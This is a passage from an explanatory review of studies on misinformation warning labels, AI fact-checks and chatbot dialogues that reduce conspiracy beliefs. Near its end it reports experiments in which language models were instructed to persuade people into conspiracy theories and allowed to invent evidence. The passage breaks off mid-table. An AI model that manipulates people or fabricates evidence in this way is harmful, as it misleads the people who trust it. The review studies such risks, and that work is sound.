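A second experiment, with 1,568 people, used a much more noticeable "FALSE" tag and asked about sharing instead of accuracy. The Post Millennial's *News stories should come with warning labels study finds* reports that people were willing to share 29.8% of false stories when there were no labels. When some false stories were labelled, people were willing to share 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unlabelled false stories.

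The label thus lowered sharing by 13.7 percentage points where it appeared and raised it by 6.4 points where it didn't. If both effects were the same at every level of coverage, labels would reduce the total sharing of false stories only when they covered at least 32% of them. The true threshold is probably lower, since the model implies that a missing label means less to readers when they know labels are rare. Still, the calculation suggests that a platform could gain very little from labeling only a few of its false posts.

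To counter the implied truth effect, Pennycook and colleagues showed a third group "TRUE" tags on headlines that fact-checkers had verified as true. The tags implied that untagged headlines had not been checked, and the effect disappeared and even slightly reversed. Many people in the group that saw only warnings said they thought the untagged headlines had been verified, but far fewer thought so when "TRUE" tags were added.

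For human fact-checkers, tagging every true story they come across would be a lot of extra work. An automated checker could do it with little effort, and could also cover more of the false posts. But the table suggests that wide coverage without "TRUE" tags has a drawback, because the more people expect an AI to have checked everything, the more credible each falsehood it misses will seem.

The effect also appears with labels that aren't fact-checks. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, studied labels that tell users an image is AI-generated. In their survey, 1,354 people judged true and false news posts, some with AI-generated images and some with human-made images. The labels reduced belief in false claims with AI-generated images. They also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, although a real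 photograph can accompany a false claim just as easily.

### What a wrong label does to a true post

The same survey found that people were more hesitant to believe a true claim when its illustration was labeled as AI-generated. The label was accurate about the image, but people treated it as a judgment on the claim.

In the strict tainted truth effect, the label itself is wrong. In an experiment by Freeze and colleagues, cited by He and colleagues, erroneous warnings reduced trust in accurate content. In another by Hameleers and Marquart, cited by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels maliciously attached to authentic news to discredit it also made the news less credible. A wrong label can have this effect because it looks the same as a correct one, and a word such as "false" contains no argument or source in which a reader could spot the mistake.

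How much this matters depends on how often true posts get flagged. If 5% of 1,000 posts are false, the 90%-accurate checker from the base-rate example flags 45 false posts and 95 true ones. Suppose a reader would otherwise believe 40% of the false posts and 60% of the true ones, and that a label reduces belief by the 27.6% that Martel and Rand found, whether or not the label is right. The labels then remove about 5 false beliefs and 16 true ones. If half of the posts are false, the labels remove about 50 false beliefs and 8 true ones.

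Wrong labels are probably less persuasive than right ones, because people also use what they know about the subject. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) reports an experiment in which the false posts people trusted most without a warning label were also the ones they trusted most with one. A wrong label may reduce trust less in a true post that many people already believe than in an unfamiliar one.

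Reducing one of the two side effects makes the other worse, unless the checker becomes more accurate. To reduce implied truth, a platform needs to flag as many false posts as possible. A checker that flags posts on weaker evidence will catch more of them, but it will also flag more true posts by mistake.

Other remedies can also reduce belief in true news, even when they don't mislabel anything. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite research by Hoes and colleagues in which three strategies against misinformation all lowered belief in false information but also made people more suspicious of authentic information. They also cite two studies in which viewers who read warnings about deepfake videos became more sceptical of both real and fake videos because they couldn't tell them apart.

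### Whether it matters that the label comes from an AI

Horne's experiment compared warning labels from different sources. In May 2023, he recruited 2,049 American users of Facebook and Twitter and showed each of them eight posts, four true and four false. A control group saw no labels. In four other groups, every false post carried a warning from an AI tool, fact-checkers, other users or the platform itself, depending on the group. Participants rated how much they trusted each post and how likely they would be to share it.

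The table gives the difference from the control group for false posts, on a scale from −1 (complete distrust, or extremely unlikely to share) to +1.

| Stated source of the warning | Fall in trust | Fall in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 0.144 | 0.064 |
| Fact-checkers | 0.121 | 0.070 |
| Other users | 0.111 | 0.044 |
| The platform | 0.100 | 0.069 |

All four warnings reduced trust. The AI label reduced it most, but its difference from the fact-checker label could easily be due to chance, and its differences from the other two were no longer statistically significant after Horne corrected for the number of comparisons. Every label except the one from other users had a reliable effect on sharing. Overall, the presence of a warning mattered more than its source.

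The source of the label did matter for people who distrusted news organisations. In that group, the AI label lowered trust in false posts by 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers and 0.20 for other users, while the platform's label had no significant effect. Among people who trusted the news, the four labels were about equally effective. One participant wrote, "I honestly trust an AI more than mainstream media". Political leaning made less difference than trust in the news, and Horne found no reliable evidence that the effect of a warning's source depended on a person's politics.

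Written fact-checks show a similar pattern. In *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, Chae and Tewksbury describe three experiments in which a total of 3,978 people read fact-checks presented as either human work or AI-assisted. Some of the AI versions were presented as written entirely by AI, and others as existing human fact-checks that AI had retrieved. Both kinds improved discernment, even among people who did not already view AI positively. In some cases, Republicans also saw less political bias in a fact-check when told that AI had played a part. Neither kind changed how people felt about the politician whose claim it corrected.

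AI labels do well with people who distrust the media, possibly because they think of machines as neutral. Researchers call this the positive machine heuristic, a rule of thumb that algorithms are more objective and precise than people. The negative version is that algorithms lack human judgment. Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested both with 291 American adults in *When an AI Says It Is False*. The fact-checker was either a human or an AI, and it either judged a story by the evidence, judged it by features typical of fake news, or didn't explain its method.

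How much people trusted the fact-checker depended on how strongly it brought each of the two beliefs to mind. People were more likely to think that machines lack human judgment when the system claimed to weigh evidence, even though they understood that method better than the one based on features. Saying that an AI weighs evidence may therefore also remind people of what they think machines can't do. The experiment tested six versions of the fact-checker with only about 49 people for each, too few for precise estimates. It measured trust in the fact-checker but didn't show whether beliefs became more accurate.

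*Label, Debunk, or Nudge?* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI that labelled health misinformation with one that debunked it. The two reduced the misinformation's credibility by similar amounts, but with only 123 participants, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between them.

Many Republicans distrust professional fact-checkers, which makes them an important group to test. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, built a simulated social media feed for 1,450 Republican participants. The feed showed invented posts endorsing real statements by Donald Trump, most of which were false, and participants could react, comment or repost. Hegemann randomly varied whether a post had a fact-checking label and whether the label came from an AI, independent fact-checkers or Community Notes.

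Labels reduced engagement with misleading posts by 1.8 percentage points, from 57.5% without a label, and helped participants tell true statements from false ones. AI labels were the most effective and reliably beat labels from independent fact-checkers, which had no dependable effect. The overall reduction is about 3% in relative terms, far below the 24.7% that Martel and Rand found for sharing. Statements by a leader whom most participants presumably supported may be harder to correct than ordinary headlines. Engagement is also a looser measure than sharing, because someone who comments on a false post may be disagreeing with it.

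### Why older studies found AI labels weaker

An earlier experiment by Seo, Xiong and Lee (2019) found that people trusted warnings from human fact-checkers more than warnings from a machine. In 2020, Yaqub and colleagues found that labels from fact-checkers deterred people from sharing false stories more than AI labels did. The AI labels even made Republicans more likely to share false stories, which Hegemann gives as the reason for repeating the test. Among liberals, however, a 2022 study by Jia and colleagues found that labels from fact-checkers, the public and algorithms worked equally well.

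Hegemann suggests that people have become used to AI since then. The timing is consistent with this, because Horne collected his data about six months after the release of ChatGPT. But if familiarity were the whole explanation, AI labels should have improved relative to the other labels among everyone, and Horne found an advantage only among people who distrusted the news.

That points to perceived neutrality, which also explains why the AI label did best among Republicans in Hegemann's study. But neutrality doesn't easily explain the older result. In 2019, Republicans were already far more likely than Democrats to say that fact-checkers favour one side, so they had a reason to prefer a machine in 2020, but they didn't. Perhaps people had to both distrust the human alternatives and think of AI as competent. Before 2022, few of them had used an AI system that seemed able to judge a news story.

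The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Yaqub and colleagues asked only about sharing, and on that measure Horne found hardly any difference between sources. When differences are that small, the ranking of sources can easily change from one sample to the next. No researcher has shown the same labels to comparable groups before and after people began using chatbots, so the explanations remain hard to separate.

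Horne points out that people may yet lose trust in AI labels as they see AI make more mistakes in other parts of their lives. The labels were correct in nearly all of these comparisons, so the comparisons show that people accept an AI's warnings about as readily as a human's, but not whether people would notice a wrong one. That makes the AI's accuracy more important, as experiments with wrong verdicts from language models confirm.

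### From survey answers to behaviour

In most of these experiments, people say what they would share, but their answers have no consequences. On a real platform, friends and colleagues see what a person posts, which gives people a reason to hold back or to show loyalty to their side. Beliefs also don't reliably predict sharing. In Horne's data, trust in a false post and willingness to share it were only weakly correlated (0.3). He cites a 2021 report in which older people shared more misinformation than younger people but were less likely to believe it.

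Labels also have very little sharing to prevent. In Horne's control group, willingness to share false posts averaged −3.26 on a scale from −4 to +4. A small group of frequent sharers may spread much of the misinformation on a platform, and an average across ordinary survey participants is weak evidence of how those sharers would respond to a label.

Thinking about accuracy is known to make people more careful about sharing, so asking about it first can change their answers about sharing. Horne asked people whether they trusted a post before he asked whether they would share it. Pennycook and colleagues had the same problem in their first experiment, where the effects on sharing were extremely small. They dropped the accuracy question from their second experiment to avoid this problem.

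Participants also pay more attention than people who are scrolling through a feed. About 90% of those who saw labels in Horne's experiment remembered seeing them. But when asked which headlines had carried one, participants correctly recalled only 60% on average, even though they had just rated eight posts one at a time. Labels could have much less effect in a feed, where someone might only half notice them among hundreds of posts.

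Figures from the platforms avoid some of these problems but have others. According to Maldita.es, Meta has reported that at least 53% of European Facebook and Instagram users who were about to share a post decided not to when they saw a fact-checker's warning. This figure measures real behaviour but has no comparison group, and some of those users would have changed their minds at any extra screen that asked them to confirm. Similarly, Rand argued in Quartz's *The risk of putting warning labels on election misinformation* that a 5% click rate on labelled misinformation isn't necessarily a success, because people click on so few of the posts in their Facebook feeds.

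There is less evidence from platforms than from surveys, and it is more mixed. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of Twitter by Papakyriakopoulos and Goodman, who found that labels overall did not change how much people interacted with posts, although warnings that gave context or a good explanation could reduce interaction. Horne is more optimistic because of a field experiment by Lin and colleagues, who showed advertisements about accuracy to 33 million Facebook users and 75,000 Twitter users. The advertisements reduced the sharing of misinformation, as laboratory studies had predicted, but they were general reminders and did not judge individual posts. To test labels in the same way, a platform would have to withhold them from a random group of users and publish the results, which is roughly what Rand has asked the companies to do.

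## Trials of fact-checks written by language models

A fact-check written by a language model can fail because its verdict is wrong or because it doesn't change what readers believe. Both happened in an early trial with ChatGPT. Trials with newer models have had much better results, but they also differ from the early trial in other ways, so better models may not fully explain the improvement.

### An early trial with ChatGPT 3.5

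In March 2023, DeVerna and colleagues began testing whether ChatGPT's fact-checks help people judge political news. All 2,159 American participants saw the same 40 real headlines, 20 true and 20 false. Half of the headlines favored Democrats and the rest favored Republicans. About half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it.

In both groups, some people saw only the headlines, and some saw a fact-check by ChatGPT under every headline. Others could click a button to see ChatGPT's fact-check, and the rest saw fact-checks written by people.

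The researchers produced the AI fact-checks by giving each headline to ChatGPT once and asking whether it was likely to be true. They used GPT-3.5, which could not search the web. The table shows its verdicts.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 (15%) | 13 (65%) | 4 (20%) |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) |

ChatGPT caught 90% of the false headlines, but it called only three of the 40 headlines true. A program that called every headline false would have caught all 20 false ones. The true headlines were more recent, so the model had probably seen less about them in training. DeVerna and colleagues tried prompts that allowed only "true" or "false" as an answer, but those prompts did not make the model more accurate overall.

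ChatGPT's fact-checks did not significantly change discernment. Among people who judged whether headlines were accurate, discernment was 4.5 percentage points lower with the fact-checks than without them (95% interval −10.0 to +0.9). Among people who said whether they would share the headlines, it was 0.4 points lower. Human-written fact-checks raised discernment by 18.1 points for belief and 9.0 points for sharing, mainly because people accepted more of the true headlines.

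Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points, a tainted truth effect. Belief in the false headlines that it expressed uncertainty about rose by 9.12 points. The next table gives estimates for every combination, which differ slightly from these figures because they are adjusted for age and education.

| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief (points) |
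|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 |

ChatGPT's wrong verdicts did the most visible damage. More puzzlingly, when it correctly called 18 headlines false, people believed those headlines no less than the control group did. They may even have believed them slightly more, but DeVerna and colleagues left this increase out of their main results because it appeared only in the adjusted figures.

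When each row is weighted by its number of headlines, belief in true headlines fell by 0.9 points and belief in false ones rose by 3.6 points. Together these changes make up the 4.5-point drop in discernment, most of which came from false headlines, which ChatGPT usually judged correctly.

Even if ChatGPT had been right about all 40 headlines, its verdicts might therefore have helped little. If people had responded to all of them as they did to the correct verdicts in the trial, belief would have risen by 4.8 points for true headlines and 2.9 points for false ones, improving discernment by only about 2 points. This estimate is uncertain because ChatGPT called only three true headlines true. People might also have taken its correct verdicts more seriously if it had been unsure less often.

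### Why people who chose to read the fact-checks believed more falsehoods

Participants who could open the fact-checks with a button opened about 54% of them. Most people opened either nearly all or only a few. When people opened the fact-check on a headline that ChatGPT correctly called false, they were 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than when they left it closed, which looks like a large backfire effect.

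However, people chose which fact-checks to open. Someone who finds a headline plausible may open the fact-check to see the headline confirmed or to see whether the AI gets it wrong, while someone who finds it absurd may not bother. Belief would then differ between people who opened a fact-check and people who didn't, even before anyone had read one.

The randomised part of the experiment supports this explanation. People with the button opened about half of the fact-checks, so if opening one had added 29 points to belief in a false headline, they would have believed false headlines about 16 points more often than the control group. The actual difference was 0.5 points, with a margin of error of about 6. Nearly all of the 29-point gap therefore comes from differences in who clicked and which headlines they clicked on.

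### How the human fact-checks differed

The human-written fact-checks differed from ChatGPT's in more than authorship, so their 18-point gain does not show that people write better fact-checks than AI. The human fact-checks were always correct, and each opened by stating plainly whether the claim was true or false, so a reader could get every headline right from the first sentence alone. Each then described the publisher as trustworthy or unreliable and added a few supporting details. ChatGPT mostly gave hedged answers.

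The researchers also told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT, but did not tell the other group that people had written theirs. Any prejudice for or against ChatGPT would therefore contribute to the difference between the groups' results.

The researchers ran the human fact-check groups between March and June 2024, more than a year after the other groups, because reviewers had asked for the comparison. They therefore could not randomly assign people between the earlier and later groups.

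An attention check also excluded a different share of people from each group. The researchers had told participants in advance to answer "Yes" to a headline about a yellow sky, and excluded everyone who did not. Among people asked about belief, this removed 67% of those who saw human fact-checks, 63% of the control group and 55% of those who saw ChatGPT's fact-checks under every headline. The people who remained in each group may have differed from those in the others in ways that affect discernment.

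Authorship alone probably explains little of the gap. In the experiments by Chae and Tewksbury, fact-checks still improved discernment when people knew that AI was involved. University of Colorado Boulder's *AI fact‑checking works, but mostly for progressives* (2026) describes two experiments by Shan, Wattal and Thatcher with 370 social media users in the United States and Britain. AI fact-checkers reduced belief in false news more than human ones did, but mainly among progressives. Conservatives responded about equally to both and relied more on the reputation of the news source.

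That is nearly the reverse of Hegemann's finding that Republicans responded best to AI labels, perhaps because she measured engagement instead of belief. But neither study suggests that people discount a fact-check just because it comes from an AI.

### A chatbot that could search the web

He and colleagues tested a much more capable system, their GPT-5.1 chatbot. Participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, half of them false, then questioned the chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. The headlines were at most six months old when the researchers chose them.

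In study 1, 412 people used both a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of the chatbot, each for four headlines. In study 2, 293 people chose one version and used it for all eight. Depending on the version and the study, the chatbot was correct on 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones.

The table shows how trust changed on the five-point scale.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | Study 1 | Study 2 |
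|---|---|---|---|
| True | True (correct) | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False (wrong) | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False (correct) | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True (wrong) | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

Correct verdicts raised trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones. Ordinary warning labels can only make people more doubtful, but the chatbot could also help these participants by confirming some true headlines they had initially distrusted.

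People also followed the chatbot when it was wrong. A wrong verdict reduced trust in a true headline about as much as a correct verdict increased it. Wrongly calling a false headline true had a smaller effect, perhaps because people had their own reasons to doubt it. The researchers did not choose which headlines the chatbot got wrong, and those headlines may have been unusually confusing or unfamiliar, so a wrong verdict on an ordinary headline could have a larger or smaller effect.

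Inconclusive answers had opposite effects in the two trials. People believed false headlines more when ChatGPT 3.5 was unsure about them, but trusted them less when the newer chatbot called them "unverifiable". The wording may explain this difference. ChatGPT 3.5 often wrote that something was possible but that it had no information, which can sound like a cautious yes. A chatbot that has just searched the web and found no confirmation gives readers more reason for doubt. But the older result comes from only two headlines, so something peculiar to those headlines could also explain it.

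### How accurate a fact-checker needs to be

These figures allow an estimate of the break-even accuracy, the point at which correct and wrong verdicts cancel out. If a chatbot is right about a share p of true headlines and wrong about the rest, the average change in trust in study 1 is:

p × 0.93 − (1 − p) × 0.96

This is zero when p = 0.96 ÷ (0.93 + 0.96), or about 51%. For false headlines, the same calculation gives 0.45 ÷ (0.78 + 0.45), or about 37%. A chatbot that is right more often than these thresholds improves trust on average, and one that is right less often worsens it. The figures from study 2 give lower thresholds, 48% for true headlines and 24% for false ones.

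The chatbots in the experiment were well above all of these thresholds. A chatbot that correctly judged 80% of true headlines would have raised trust in true headlines by 0.55 points on average, even if it had been wrong about all the rest. At 91%, the gain would have been 0.76 points.

The calculation assumes that people respond to each verdict the same way however accurate the chatbot is. But people who catch a chatbot making many mistakes may start to ignore it, which would reduce both the harm and the benefit.

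It also ignores inconclusive verdicts, which can reduce trust in true news more than wrong verdicts do, depending on how readers interpret them. ChatGPT 3.5 judged 15% of true headlines correctly and 20% incorrectly, and gave an "unsure" verdict on the other 65%. If people had responded to those verdicts as they did in study 1, trust in true headlines would have fallen by 0.46 points, almost entirely because of the "unsure" verdicts. If they had responded as in study 2, trust would have risen by 0.08 points.

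Public chatbots vary in how well they check facts. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked popular chatbots about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse.

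In the same month, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that several models had repeated false claims about AI-generated images, wars and royal disputes. The models made some of these errors after Full Fact had published a correction.

Both tests concentrated on false or fake material, so they do not show whether the chatbots would pass the 51% threshold for true headlines.

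### Would people have changed their minds anyway?

Everyone in the experiments by He and colleagues used a chatbot between their first and second ratings of the headlines, so some of the change in ratings may have come from having a second chance to think.

*Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025) describes an experiment that included a control group. People who received personalised replies from an AI moved their ratings of true and false statements 0.35 points closer to the truth, compared with 0.10 points for people who updated their ratings without it. Without the control group, the researchers would have overestimated the AI's effect by 40%.

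If second thoughts also moved trust by 0.10 points towards the truth in study 1, then the chatbot's correct verdicts improved trust slightly less than the table suggests, and its wrong verdicts did slightly more harm. The break-even accuracy would rise from 51% to 56% for true headlines and from 37% to 45% for false ones. A chatbot that was right 80% of the time would have had no net benefit on true headlines only if second thoughts alone had raised trust by 0.55 points, which seems unlikely.

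Second thoughts also can't easily explain why people moved away from the truth after a wrong verdict. The chatbot almost certainly caused much of that change. But it could have changed people's answers more than their beliefs. Participants had to consult it and then immediately answer the same question again, so some may have felt that the researchers expected them to follow its advice.

*Althea* (2026) describes a trial in which one group researched claims themselves, with instructions on how to check them but no help from AI. Comparing a chatbot with this kind of self-search shows how much of the benefit comes from the AI rather than from spending several minutes on a headline.

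### Further evidence from newer models

Renault and colleagues tested fact-checks by language models in a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the fact-checks made beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. This is important support for the results of He and colleagues because it doesn't depend on the same chatbot or headlines.

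Rand summarizes the result as beliefs moving toward the fact-check's verdict, which is not always correct. The public Grok and Perplexity bots agreed with human fact-checkers on little more than half of a sample of posts from X, although the human fact-checkers agreed with one another on only 64%.

Smaller trials also found that people do better while an AI helps them. MIT Media Lab's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* reports a four-week study of 67 people, who were 21% more accurate at detecting fake news when a chatbot assisted them.

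In *CANDY*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on Chinese misinformation and then studied people who used them. People with different levels of education were faster and more accurate with a model's help, even though the models were too inaccurate to work alone. The models were especially unreliable on events after their training text ended, and the most common flaw in their explanations was invented facts.

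### When politics affects the response

He and colleagues expected people to respond better to a chatbot that shared their politics. Most participants recognised which way each version leaned, but this made little difference to how much their trust changed.

The chatbot's perceived politics mattered only for true headlines that were far from a participant's own politics. Trust in these headlines rose less when the participant also saw the chatbot as politically distant, and more when they saw it as moderate. For false headlines, the chatbot's perceived politics had no detectable effect.

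People still preferred a chatbot that shared their political leaning when they had a choice. In study 2, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning version and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. Partisan preferences may therefore have more effect on which fact-checker people use than on how they respond to its answers.

Renault and colleagues found a stronger partisan effect with a real product. Democrats and Republicans responded differently to a fact-check when they learned it came from Grok, but not when they learned it came from Perplexity. Unlike Perplexity, Grok is associated with X, whose owner, Elon Musk, is a prominent political figure, and Grok's developers have promoted it as an alternative to "woke" chatbots. The chatbots that He and colleagues built had no public reputation, so participants had to judge them by their sources and answers.

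DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested the effect of reputation more directly. They had 2,144 Americans each talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read that the chatbot was biased against their party, which reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. Attacks on a chatbot's neutrality can therefore weaken its corrections, but most of the effect remained in this experiment.

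A chatbot might overcome some of this distrust by citing sources that the reader trusts. Zhu, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Citation Choices in AI-Generated Fact-Checking*, showed 682 Americans partisan misinformation, followed by an AI verdict that cited sources from the reader's own side, the other side or a third party. Sources from the reader's own side made the correction more effective when the false story also favoured that side, but not overall. For example, a Republican who had read a false story that favoured Republicans would be easier to correct with a conservative source.

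One explanation is that a source is more convincing when it goes against its own side's interests. A conservative outlet has little reason to deny a story that helps conservatives unless the story is false.

Choosing sources for their politics could also make the chatbot less accurate. The right-leaning version that He and colleagues built was less accurate on true headlines than the left-leaning one. By the break-even formula, if accuracy fell from 91% to 80%, the average gain in trust in true headlines would shrink by about a quarter. Sources matched to the reader would have to be considerably more persuasive to make up for that.

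### How far better models explain the better results

He and colleagues suggest several reasons why their chatbot helped people when ChatGPT 3.5 had not. They had set it up for fact-checking and let it search the web, their headlines were all recent, and participants could question the chatbot instead of reading a screenshot of one answer.

The table uses the results of the two trials to roughly compare the effect of better verdicts with the effect of how people responded. It combines the responses from each trial with either ChatGPT 3.5's actual verdicts or a perfect set, and shows the resulting change in discernment as a percentage of the rating scale's length.

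| How people respond to each verdict | With ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts | With perfect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| As in the ChatGPT 3.5 trial | −4.5 | +2 |
| As in study 1 with GPT-5.1 | +7 | +43 |
| As in study 2 with GPT-5.1 | +23 | +49 |

Better verdicts help in every row, but people who responded as participants did in 2023 (first row) would have gained almost nothing from a perfect fact-checker. If people had responded as they did in the newer trial, even ChatGPT 3.5's verdicts would have improved discernment. The large gains in the newer trial needed both better verdicts and people who acted on them.

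The comparison is crude because one trial asked people whether they believed a headline and the other asked how much they trusted it. The newer trial also had no control group, which probably exaggerates the gains in the lower two rows. But if people changed their ratings by 0.10 points on each kind of headline simply by reconsidering, that would account for only 5 percentage points of those gains.

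Improvements in the models may have changed how people responded. ChatGPT 3.5 often gave a hedged answer with no sources, while the newer chatbot opened with a verdict and nearly always cited recent articles. People also had almost three more years to get used to AI, and some may have come to trust it more.

Being able to ask questions is less likely to be essential. The human fact-checks in the trial by DeVerna and colleagues were fixed texts, yet they raised discernment by 18 points. People can also take part in a conversation without paying much attention. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) describes a trial in which a chatbot helped people check a claim about Amish support for Donald Trump. When it asked one American participant to describe a picture, the participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic." The chatbot then explained that the picture showed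 a parade in Ohio in 2020.

Better models explain only part of the improvement in accuracy. He and colleagues took all their false headlines and 38% of their true ones from fact-checking organisations, and they had told the chatbot to consult that same kind of source. For many headlines, it could therefore find a verdict that a person had already published.

In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers asked 15 models to predict PolitiFact's ratings of more than 6,000 claims on a six-point scale. Reasoning and web search helped little, while evidence the researchers had selected helped more. By contrast, Singh and colleagues found that search greatly improved Grok's verdicts on posts from X. Search may help more with recent posts than with PolitiFact's claims, which went back 18 years. The results may also differ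 because predicting one of six ratings is harder than telling true from false.

Better models with access to good evidence are the most likely reason AI fact-checks now confirm most true headlines instead of casting doubt on them. Better models and evidence explain less of the change in how people respond to a correct verdict. To measure the model's contribution directly, researchers would need to show randomly chosen people answers from an old and a new model to the same headlines, in the same format.

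## Dialogues that change firmly held false beliefs

People who judge headlines in an experiment usually have little stake in them. Conspiracy theories are a harder test, because believers often know the subject well and have their own reasons for believing them. Many psychologists have argued that such beliefs satisfy a need for certainty or control, so facts do little to change them. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected instead that earlier corrections had failed because they didn't address each believer's own reasons.

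### How the conversations worked

The researchers ran two main experiments with Americans recruited online. Both followed the same steps:

1. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found credible and the evidence that had convinced them.
2. The language model GPT-4 Turbo condensed the theory into one sentence. Participants rated their confidence in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), and the researchers excluded anyone who gave a rating below 50.
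3. The model received each participant's reasons and rating, with instructions to persuade the person that the theory was wrong. It answered those reasons, the participant replied, and this continued for three rounds, or 8.4 minutes on average.
4. Participants rated the same sentence again. In the first experiment, they also rated it 10 days and two months later.

A randomly chosen control group talked to the same model about a neutral subject, such as whether cats or dogs are better.

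In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group (95% interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. In both experiments, belief fell by about 20% from its starting level among people who discussed their theory, and by 1% to 3% in the control groups. Most people still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed it ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

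The effect had not detectably faded after two months. About 14% of participants missed the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the average reduction would still have been 12.7 points. However, a lasting change in one belief does not mean that people have learned to spot other false claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, found that people became worse at spotting fake news on their own over a month of similar dialogues.

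Belief in 15 other well-known conspiracy theories also fell, by about 3 points on average, although the conversations hadn't been about them. Participants may have become better at judging conspiracy theories, or just more suspicious of all of them, including true ones. Among the 1.2% of participants who named a real conspiracy, such as the CIA's MK Ultra experiments, belief in it did not detectably fall, but the group was so small that the estimate ranged from a 39-point drop to a 52-point rise.

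The researchers also hired a professional fact-checker to check 128 claims the model made in example conversations about the 11 main types of theory. The fact-checker rated 127 true, one misleading and none false.

### The correction to the original study

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems with its data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190. The average reduction is still about 20%, but the detailed figures above come from the original analysis and may have changed slightly.

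Other evidence makes it unlikely that the effect came from these errors. Nyhan, who helped make the backfire effect famous, said that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories that were still forming, in an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024.

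### Who agrees to talk

Everyone in these experiments had chosen to take part in a paid online study. Costello, Pennycook and Rand doubt that many entrenched believers would choose to talk to a debunking chatbot, and their study can't show how people active in conspiracy groups would respond. If only one in ten believers had such a conversation, and belief fell by 20% among them, average belief among all believers would fall by 2%.

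It is not clear whether the dialogues work less well on committed believers. People who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world changed their belief by only about 6 points more than the control group. But *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election, and found that belief dropped most among those who held it most strongly, though they also had the most room to drop.

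### Is it the facts or the messenger?

The dialogues might work because of the evidence in them, because an AI seems neutral, or because people find a conversation engaging. *Just the Facts* (2026), a further study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, tried to separate these explanations by changing one feature of the dialogue at a time. It tested eight versions of the conversation with 1,297 people. It reports that the effect weakened greatly only when the model was told to persuade people without using factual evidence.

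Hopkins and colleagues' results fit with this. Simply telling people that their claim about the election was incorrect did less to change their beliefs than a dialogue that answered the claim. Tailoring the dialogue to a person's values worked no better than tailoring it to the information they had cited.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested whether it matters who people think they are talking to. All 955 participants talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others to an "expert". They also varied whether the model wrote in a human-like style. Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and confidence in other unsupported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by about 5. Neither the label nor the style made a detectable difference.

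The "expert" label only implied a human. Of the people who saw it, 45% clearly described a human in their later comments, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result. More people quit after seeing the "expert" label (48%) than the AI label (43%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that everyone who quit would have kept their original belief.

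The source may still have a small effect on persuasion. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* concludes that the conversations worked despite people knowing they were talking to an AI, not because of it. People don't seem to need special faith in AI to be persuaded by it, but a reason to distrust it can make them resist, as in the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison.

### Using the same method to promote conspiracies

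If a model can talk people out of a conspiracy theory, it might also talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75, which left room for belief to rise or fall. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against the theory.

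An automated check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in the first, second and fourth experiments. The table shows the average change in belief, in points, and how many of the model's checkable claims were false when it argued for the theory.

| Model | Argued for the theory | Argued against it | False claims when arguing for it |
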